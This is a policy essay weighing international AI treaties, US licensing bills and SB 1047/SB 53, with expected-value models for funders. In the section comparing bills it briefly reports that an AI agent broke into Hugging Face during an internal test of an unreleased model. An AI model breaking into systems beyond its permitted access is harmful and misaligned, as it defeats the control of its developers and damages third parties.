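Sceptics doubt that states could detect cheating. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which would put it below the treaty's monitoring threshold.

This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. It estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical, and suggests that inspectors could keep track of many of the critical ones. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers would help. But the draft acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach to AI unnoticed. The treaty is therefore easiest to verify while AI progress still depends on very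 large numbers of specialised chips.

A state might also defect openly. Under the draft, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities. The authors argue that stating these responses in advance makes the threat clearer and helps prevent its abuse. They also expect governments that understand the danger to see little benefit in winning the race. That reasoning wouldn't persuade a government that doesn't believe superintelligence would be dangerous, or believes that it could control its own.

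The threat is also least credible against the United States and China, the two states that matter most. They would initially make up the treaty's governing council, which acts only by consensus and must approve any inspection of a suspected site, so either could block an inspection of its own facilities. The draft partly compensates by letting each country run its own intelligence effort and by requiring inspectors from both to approve the larger permitted training runs. But if one caught the other cheating, its main options would be to resume development itself or risk a conflict between nuclear powers.

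The paper cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. Most people would call that a partial success, but under the strict weakest-member rule that the paper applies to superintelligence, a single such failure could be fatal.

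Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on as before. He would rather the European Union and the United States enforce existing laws against the leading companies now. Scher and colleagues address the delay by proposing a staged approach that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures. They acknowledge that the political will for the full treaty doesn't yet exist.

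### The call by 20 countries

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed a much milder text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want mandatory testing and independent evaluation before companies release models, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability levels. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

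These requests don't all need the same members. A company that allows independent testing, or a government that shares incident reports, can help even if no others do. Common standards become more valuable as more countries adopt them, and there may be a threshold if companies comply only once enough large markets have adopted them. An institution meant to verify limits on the most capable models would do little without the countries where companies build those models, and neither the United States nor China signed.

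The organisers seem to have designed the call to gain signatories over time. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that it is still open to other leaders and that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, hopes both countries will join later. The organisers chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown, which makes the call easier to sign but means that even universal support would not stop a race. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call isn't binding, creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds.

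US opposition is a serious obstacle. At the UN that same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). Renata Dwan, who worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, that some developing countries suspected safety rules would block their access to AI. A treaty that denied chips to non-members could strengthen that suspicion, although it would also give those countries a reason to join. Dwan thinks agreement on the need to discuss safety has grown recently.

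Countries without frontier developers can still offer access to their markets. In November, at a UN summit in Barbados, French President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, similarly wants every country to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

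Making market access conditional on compliance could work somewhat like the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, and it wouldn't need the US government's consent. Each additional market that adopts the condition makes it more expensive for a company to refuse, until complying costs less than leaving. But the condition gives governments no leverage over a company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only in its home country.

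At the same summit, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to set up, by next year, an independently overseen framework for managing AI risks, according to The Brussels Times. He was asking them to begin discussions, so the binding limits that the Red Lines campaign wanted by the end of 2026 were still a long way off.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The two countries whose participation matters most are talking to each other separately. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that they would meet for the dialogue by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that the two countries are setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents and expect to exchange methods for testing models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch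 New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes his remarks.

A warning channel needs only two members to be useful, since it could prevent one government from mistaking the other's AI accident for an attack. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion article, argues that the nuclear hotline of 1963 is an imperfect comparison. Both sides then knew what a nuclear incident was, but the US and China have no shared definition of an AI incident. The channel also doesn't verify what either side is building.

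Trump and President Xi Jinping met again on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi said, more generally, that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would require the two countries to manage chip controls together, whereas the United States currently uses them against China.

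The dialogue could lead to a wider agreement. The *Indian Express* article calls the dialogue a minimum foundation and recommends several layers of rules instead of a single treaty, with international verification only for the most capable systems. In cybersecurity, UN experts first met in 2004 and agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015. The article takes this as evidence that such norms need the main adversaries to take part, but it also concludes that a decade-long process is too slow for AI.

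### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, show how giving every participant a veto can stall a treaty. The talks are held under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified, and its members decide by consensus. In Geneva in November, states agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, campaigners said that most countries supported work towards a treaty and blamed Russia, the United States and other military powers for blocking stronger language.

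Consensus sets the highest possible threshold for adoption, so a funder who persuades one more government to support a treaty changes nothing while one determined opponent remains. That government's support might matter a great deal if supporters moved the negotiations elsewhere. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s, when talks under the same convention produced only partial limits. Willing states negotiated a complete ban outside the convention. The ban came into force in 1999 after 40 ratifications, but without the United States, Russia or China.

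A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could do some good with partial membership, because each army that gives up such weapons reduces the danger to civilians. It would do much less to restrain the military powers that now resist binding rules. Those powers might also be slower to give up the weapons if they expected their rivals to keep them.

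## How should rival designs for AI licensing be compared?

Campaigners for a national AI law must choose which design to back and how hard to push for it. A strict licensing bill may do far more good than a bill that only requires audits, but it is less likely to pass. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed at least four serious designs for controlling the most capable models. These differ in kind as well as in strictness, so a funder can't treat a mild design as a weaker version of a strict one.

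### Why half a licence is a different policy

In *Comparative Economic Organization* (1991), the economist Oliver Williamson compared markets, firms and hybrids of the two, such as long-term contracts. Each form combines features that depend on one another. When one company buys parts from another, the supplier keeps whatever it saves by working more efficiently, and either side can sue. When two divisions of the same firm trade, courts generally won't hear their disputes, so managers settle them. This lets the firm change course quickly, but head office may take the savings when a division cuts its costs.

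Williamson had argued earlier that a firm can't combine the advantages of both forms. Head office might promise to interfere only when that would help, but the division can't enforce the promise, so the division's incentives weaken anyway. Following Herbert Simon, he thought economists should compare such forms as whole alternatives before adjusting the details of any one.

A licensing regime requires developers to get approval before they release a model. A milder law might let them release models freely but allow the regulator to block any it finds dangerous. The two laws differ most when the regulator does nothing. Suppose developers finish 100 models in a year and the regulator has enough staff to assess 60. Licensing would keep the other 40 off the market, including many harmless ones, while the milder law would let companies release all 40, including any dangerous ones. Cutting the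 regulator's budget would delay more models under licensing and let more through unchecked under the milder law.

Removing part of a licensing regime can also turn it into a different kind of law. A bill that kept the application process but removed the power to refuse would be a disclosure law. Williamson was writing about companies, and some features of a bill do vary by degree, such as the size of a fine or the length of a waiting period. Marginal reasoning works well enough for those features, but badly for deciding who has to act before a model can be released.

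### Four bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the designs. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The fourth design, from Sanders and Casar, combines a ban with a permit system.

| Bill | Trigger | Who decides | Main sanction | When it applies |
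|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval | Before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary | Power to block release; liability for harm to third parties | Emergency orders almost at once, most measures after 18 months |
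| FRONTIER Act (July text, revised in November) | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Commerce under secretary, or the Commerce Secretary in an emergency | Suspension of development; civil or criminal penalties | Regular audits, with suspension if catastrophe is imminent |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence for the ban; training with more than 10²⁵ operations for the pause | Secretary of a new Department of AI | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of the right to operate | Pause at once, until the department has rules in place |

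Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only full licensing regime among the three Commerce Department designs. Independent organisations would test each model, and the regulator would have to approve it before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would make the Trump administration's current approach a formal requirement. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argues against leaving the approach voluntary because companies face a collective action problem, in which a company that slows down for safety falls behind its rivals.

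Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties.

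The FRONTIER Act would license auditors rather than models. Under the July version, a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including any later substantial modification of the model, and it would place heavier duties on developers that have spent the most on AI over the previous 36 months, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Trahan's revision still contains no binding federal safety standards. Its main change would leave stricter state laws in place.

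The sponsors of the ban have changed its scope since they announced it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill they introduced on 23 September covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, according to the release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. That is a higher bar, since a system could match people at many tasks without surpassing them in most domains. Both versions also cover any system that could disempower humanity.

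The pause would apply to less capable systems than the FRONTIER Act would. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives its trigger as 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Act's. Tom's Guide reports that the new department would issue permits and could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it.

No single scale of strictness fits all these bills. The MONITOR Act is stricter than SAFE at release, because a developer can't release a model until the regulator approves it. But SAFE would apply earlier, which could matter more. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented it.

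Jayapal's framework would license AI companies according to their size, as Broadband Breakfast reports. Congress itself would decide whether those valued at $1 billion or more could operate, while smaller ones would apply to a new authority for a charter. Companies would have to reapply every ten years, and could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both. High-risk systems would also need approval before release. The framework doesn't yet define an "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses it would cover.

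### What happens while the regulator is being set up

Any new regulator takes time to hire staff and write rules, and the bills treat this period differently. SAFE would let companies keep developing and releasing models for 18 months unless the Commerce Secretary issued an emergency order. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop development above the threshold until the department was ready. A delay in setting up the regulator would therefore leave dangerous work unchecked for longer under SAFE and hold up useful work for longer under the Sanders–Casar bill.

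Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait SAFE's biggest problem. If the danger that a law could prevent were spread evenly over the next five years, an 18-month delay would lose 30 per cent of the benefit. The loss would be greater if the danger came early. If Congress enacted SAFE in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. The emergency power would be available sooner, but only to a Commerce Secretary appointed by a president who opposes most AI regulation.

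None of the bills is likely to become law quickly, given the votes needed and the threat of a veto. All of them expire when the current Congress ends in January, though Sanders intends to revive his in the next one, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Sponsors can therefore change the designs before the next Congress begins, and funders can try to influence those changes.

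### A strong bill against a weak one

In an invented example, suppose a funder can pay for only one campaign, and neither of two bills would pass without one. The strong bill would do 100 units of good, and a campaign would give it a 5 per cent chance of passing, so that campaign is worth 5 units. The weak bill would do 10 units of good, and a campaign would give it a 40 per cent chance, so that campaign is worth 4 units.

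The strong bill is worth slightly more, but if its chance of passing were 3 per cent instead of 5, it would be worth only 3 units, less than the other bill. Nobody can estimate a bill's chances to within two percentage points, so such a small difference gives little reason to prefer the strong bill. The bills' effects on each other are likely to matter more.

The weak law might be a stepping stone. If it passes, suppose Congress later replaces it with the strong one with probability q. The replacement would add 90 units to the 10 already gained, so the weak campaign is worth

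0.4 × (10 + 90q)

This exceeds 5 once q is above about 2.8 per cent, so a 1 in 30 chance that the weak law leads to the strong one would change the ranking.

That figure holds only if the strong law passes early enough to have its full benefit. If a weak law followed by a late strong one were worth 50 units in total, q would have to exceed 6.25 per cent, and if they were worth only 20 units, 25 per cent.

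The weak law might also block the strong one. Suppose that, if neither campaign succeeds, Congress still has a probability r of passing the strong law later, perhaps after an accident. Each campaign then gets credit only for the good it adds to what would have happened anyway:

- Strong campaign: 0.05 × (100 − 100r)
- Weak campaign: 0.4 × (10 + 90q − 100r)

| Chance of the strong law later without the weak one (r) | Value of the strong campaign | Value of the weak campaign if it blocks the strong law completely (q = 0) | q needed for the weak campaign to win |
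|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 4 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 4.75 | 2 | 7.6% |
| 10% | 4.5 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 20% | 4 | −4 | 22.2% |

When r is 20 per cent and the weak law completely blocks the strong one, a campaign for the weak law does as much harm as a campaign for the strong law does good. The weak law is beneficial in itself, but it removes a one in five chance of a law ten times better.

In every row, the weak campaign is the better choice if q is more than about 2 or 3 percentage points higher than r. With these numbers, the choice therefore depends mainly on whether passing the weak law makes the strong law more or less likely. A funder could be badly wrong about either probability and still choose correctly, as long as they are right about which is larger.

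### Evidence that weak laws lead to strong ones

A weak law can make a strong one easier to pass by creating an agency, training its staff and accustoming companies to inspection. The agency also collects evidence about what goes wrong. Opponents then have a weaker case that the government can't do the job.

American drug regulation followed this course. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines but didn't require anyone to test a drug before selling it. In 1938, after the medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a drug was safe, and they could then sell it unless the regulator objected in time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in other countries, Congress required companies to get the regulator's approval before selling a drug. The law thus went from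 no review, to a power to block, to licensing, and the agency that enforced the first law also enforced the last. But this took 56 years, and disasters prompted both changes, so we can't tell how much the earlier laws helped bring about the later ones.

Something similar may be happening in AI policy. In September, six technology executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that included outside audits. The Associated Press reports that the accord did not rule out future regulation. The White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for leading developers to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues, and Schiff's bill would make voluntary testing a legal requirement. This counts somewhat against the worry that voluntary testing reduces the demand for law. However, the bills followed a summer of alarming incidents and an election, which may explain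 them better than the accord does. They are also still proposals, so they can't show that passing a weak law leads to a stronger one.

### Evidence that weak laws block strong ones

A weak law can block a strong one most directly through federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule that would have required health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. The tobacco industry preferred a federal law, and in 1965 Congress required a mild warning on packets alone. Until 1969, the law also barred the commission and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements. Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971, so the weak law delayed stronger federal action without preventing it.

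*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would have lasted three years and could have been renewed. It would have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Frontier safety, which California, New York and Illinois regulate through their own laws, would have become a federal matter. Supporters of a national standard did not want companies to have to follow different rules in each state.

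In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), a coalition of safety and consumer groups urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a federal audit law would do 10 units of good but override state laws that do 15. Its net value would be −5, so a campaign that gives it a 40 per cent chance of passing would do 2 units of expected harm.

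By December, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE draft and the revised FRONTIER Act all left stronger state laws alone, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable political shift. The risk of an override has shrunk but not gone away. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September draft combined a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. Sponsors who need Republican votes may have to accept a similar trade. A funder who supports one of the current bills should therefore decide in advance which version would no longer be worth supporting.

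A weak law can also block a strong one even if it doesn't override other laws, because politicians who have passed it can claim to have dealt with the problem. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed companies to go on selling tens of thousands of existing chemicals without new safety tests, and Congress didn't substantially strengthen it until 2016. The weak law may have caused that delay, or there may not have been enough support for a stronger law anyway.

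Advocates disagree about which effect to expect. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would let the government block unsafe models and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Casar replied that slowing down wasn't enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar should welcome Amodei's law as a first step if it would build the capacity to enforce a ban, but he would be right to oppose it if it would persuade Congress that the danger was under control, even though it would be better than no law.

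### Who would benefit from a licence?

So far, the calculation has assumed that a strong licensing law would do good. Critics of licensing doubt this, and one of their oldest arguments is that established companies can use licences to protect themselves from competition. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and that regulators design it mainly for the industry's benefit. A company with a large legal department can afford an application that a new rival can't, and it can lobby for standards that its own models already meet.

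President Trump asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that might bankrupt them. Stigler's theory implies that they seldom would, so AI companies' public support for a proposal is a reason to check whether it would hurt their rivals more than them. But the companies' support varies between proposals. Amodei rejects a pause, for instance, and the endorsements of the Sanders–Casar bill that the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) came from individual employees of AI companies.

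Sponsors can reduce the burden on new companies by exempting small developers. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original FRONTIER Act, argues in a release that basing the Act's duties on large research spending would leave smaller innovators free to build. This answers part of the objection, although a company that grows past the limit suddenly faces new costs. Jayapal's framework offers less protection, since small companies would need charters too, and the largest would have to lobby Congress for theirs.

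A licence also gives power to whoever grants it. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would require companies to give the Secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, and would let the Secretary decide which AI counts as "advanced". A president could use such powers to reward allies or punish critics. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, and that wider access would help society defend itself.

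Defenders of licensing can reply that a few companies already control the most capable models, and that voters have no say over them. Under a useful test from Williamson's later work, a flaw counts decisively against an arrangement only if someone can describe a feasible alternative that would do better. A regulator with published standards, independent testers and decisions that companies can challenge in court may concentrate power less than an unsupervised company or Secretary. The MONITOR Act's outside testers have an advantage here over government evaluators, though companies might pressure testers they pay.

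### Slower innovation and outdated thresholds

Licensing would also delay useful models. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year, with little improvement in their effectiveness. Other economists found that drug research also became less productive in Britain, though by less, which suggests that the law caused only part of the American decline. An AI model that helps researchers find treatments could have similar benefits, and patients would lose some of them while the model waited for approval. Amodei adds that a pause could allow authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, which again raises the problem of foreign participation.

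Narrower rules would delay less useful work. Amodei's suggested waiting period would apply before a company used a new model to develop the next one, so customers could presumably use the model in the meantime. A regulator could also approve routine updates quickly and reserve long reviews for large increases in ability. Because the delay depends heavily on a licence's scope, a single estimate for "licensing" could be wrong for every actual bill.

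Critics have a strong case that fixed thresholds go out of date. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues accept, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. Developers could therefore redesign a model just above the FRONTIER Act's trigger to fall below it within months, while a model that uses ten times the compute of the Sanders–Casar trigger would take about two years to fall below that one. Ordinary models may also grow large enough to require an unnecessary review.

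Limits based on money also have gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, would cover systems that used more than $100 million of computing in training and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model.

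Letting the regulator move the threshold would keep it up to date, but it would also give the regulator the kind of discretion that worries people who fear concentrated power. Congress could limit that discretion by requiring the regulator to publish its evidence and revise the threshold on a fixed schedule. The problem is harder for superintelligence, because a regulator would have to decide when improvements across many abilities add up to a system that the law forbids.

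### When the strong law might do harm

If a licensing law might do more harm than good, its importance could be negative. In that case, a higher chance of passing makes the campaign worse, and so does extra money that raises that chance. The 80,000 Hours scale can't represent this, because it adds logarithms and a negative number has no real logarithm. A funder who scored only the size of the problem would still get a large positive figure.

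Suppose the strong bill, if it passes, has an 80 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Passing it then has an expected value of 60 units, and with a 5 per cent chance of passing, the campaign for it is worth 3. The campaign for a weak bill with no such risk is still worth 4. If the strong bill's chance of harm is 10 per cent, the two campaigns are worth the same, and if it is 50 per cent, the strong campaign is worth nothing.

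| Chance that the strong law does 100 units of harm | Expected value of the strong law | Value of a campaign with a 5% chance of passing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 5 |
| 10% | 80 | 4 |
| 20% | 60 | 3 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | −20 | −1 |

A negative value also reverses the argument about stepping stones. If the strong law's expected value is below 10 units, a weak law that leads to it loses value, and a weak law that blocks it becomes more attractive. Opponents of licensing might therefore support an audit law because it could block licensing, which is also why supporters of licensing might resist it.

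The harm in this example is as large as the benefit, which may understate the case for licensing. Congress can amend or repeal a law that delays useful models, but it could not undo a catastrophe that the law would have prevented. Critics can answer that the companies and officials who gain power from a licence will resist giving up that power.

Better drafting can also make a campaign more valuable. If a modest sum spent on legal work reduced the chance of harm from 20 to 10 per cent, the strong campaign's value would rise from 3 units to 4. Without that work, campaigners would have to raise the bill's chance of passing from 5 to 6.7 per cent to achieve the same gain.

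## Is a failed campaign worth nothing, and does a successful one last?

On a step curve, a campaign is worth nothing if its law fails and the law's full value if it passes. Both assumptions are too simple, because a defeated bill can shape a later one, and a law that passes may become outdated, be repealed, or be one that legislators would have passed a few years later anyway.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

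In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener covering AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down, and they could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

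Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of large models. But he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he promised to work with the legislature on another approach. He then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53.

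The table compares the two bills, based on the text of SB 1047 and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, which describes both.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but a public report before release |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
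| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's duties to disclose information but lost nearly all of its power to stop a developer. Since SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million, its maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least about $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53.

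Some of these cuts came late. In July 2025, an Assembly committee's amendments added annual audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). By September, legislators had removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and replaced public reports on the risks of models used inside a company with confidential summaries for the state (California Legislature, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

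Much of the coalition behind SB 1047 stayed together. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists three sponsors, and two of them, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, also sponsored SB 53. Opposition softened too. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that OpenAI had resisted SB 1047. Anthropic had said only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it later endorsed SB 53, and its letter of support mentioned the lessons of the earlier bill. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, helped lead the Governor's expert group. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observes that the group's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed, though the group said little about legal liability.

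The most useful lesson carried over was probably what the Governor would sign, because the legislature had never been the obstacle. SB 1047 passed its first Senate vote by 32 to 1, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. SB 53 passed its final votes by 29 to 8 and 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. Other lessons had less effect. The expert group advised against thresholds based on company size, but SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

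### What one sequence can tell a funder

The link between SB 1047 and SB 53 is well documented. The veto of SB 1047 led to the expert group whose report SB 53 set out to implement. It is much harder to say what would have happened without SB 1047. Leading developers had already promised to publish safety plans, so California might have required them to do so anyway. If Wiener had started with a disclosure bill, Newsom might have signed it in 2024, in which case SB 1047 delayed the law by a year.

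SB 1047 is also an unusual case because its veto came with a promise to try again, which few vetoes do. People study it partly because it had a successor, so a fair test would also include all the AI bills that failed and led to nothing.

Local referendums offer a broader sample. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang et al., 2023) examined votes on land conservation. Places where a measure narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums, and pass about 0.28 more, than places where one narrowly passed. A narrow win therefore added about 0.72 successful referendums overall rather than a full one. This suggests that defeat is often temporary. We can't tell from this whether a failed campaign achieves more than no campaign, because every place in the comparison had held a vote.

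For a campaign that will probably lose, even a small effect of failure matters a great deal. Take the strong bill from the earlier example, which would do 100 units of good and has a 5 per cent chance of passing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a failed campaign raises the chance of a weaker law by 30 percentage points, and that the weaker law would do 20 units of good. Failure is then worth 6 units, and the campaign is worth

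0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7

This is more than double the 5 units that a step curve gives, before subtracting the cost of the second campaign.

Failure can also do harm, because a threatening bill may lead its opponents to organise or to seek a law that prevents similar bills elsewhere. In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium that would have largely blocked states from enforcing their own AI rules, until the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports. SB 1047 may have had little to do with that proposal, but a funder should consider the risk of such a reaction. If failure did 6 units of harm instead of 6 units of good, the same campaign would be worth −0.7.

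### Persistence and contingency

MacAskill and colleagues, whose report also defines leverage, divide the value of a change into three factors:

value added = significance × persistence × contingency

For a law, persistence is T, the time it is in force if the campaign succeeds. Contingency is ΔT/T, the share of that time that is due to the campaign. Significance is ΔV/ΔT, the average good done per extra year. Persistence times contingency is ΔT, the counterfactual persistence.

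Suppose a campaign wins a licensing law that does 10 units of good a year for 20 years. Without the campaign, Congress would have passed the law five years later, and it would have ended on the same date. Contingency is 5/20, or 0.25, so the campaign is worth 10 × 20 × 0.25 = 50 units. A funder who credited the campaign with all 20 years would count 200 units.

Significance depends on which years the campaign adds. If the law did 20 units of good in each of its first five years, perhaps because AI was most dangerous then, and 10 units a year afterwards, a campaign that added those first five years would be worth 20 × 20 × 0.25 = 100 units. Using the law's average of 12.5 units a year would give only 62.5.

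If the later law would also have lasted 20 years, the campaign brings the law forward without making it last longer, so ΔT is zero and significance is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues offer an alternative for such cases. Significance becomes the average good done per year, and contingency becomes the share of the law's total value due to the action. In the example where the early years matter more, the law does 250 units of good over 20 years if it passes now, or 12.5 a year, and 200 units if it passes five years later. The alternative contingency is 50/250, or 0.2, and the campaign is worth 12.5 × 20 × 0.2 = 50 units.

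In practice, nobody knows whether or when the law would otherwise pass. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of the law passing now from 20 to 30 per cent, and that if the law fails now, it has an even chance of passing in five years. The law does 10 units of good a year and would end 20 years from now, whenever it passes. The campaign raises the expected time in force from 10 years to 11.25, which is worth 12.5 units. If defeat were permanent, the campaign would be worth 20 units.

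MacAskill and colleagues also describe a version with a separate factor for the probability that the policy exists. In this version, a small percentage increase in a law's chance of being in force is worth as much as the same percentage increase in its expected life or in the good it does each year. A funder could therefore do as much good by making a law harder to repeal as by making it more likely to pass.

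### What close votes reveal

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured how long policies last by tracing more than 800 state policies put to referendums in the United States since 1900. Each vote was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. The abstract of his paper, *Persistence in Policy: Evidence from Close Votes*, appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

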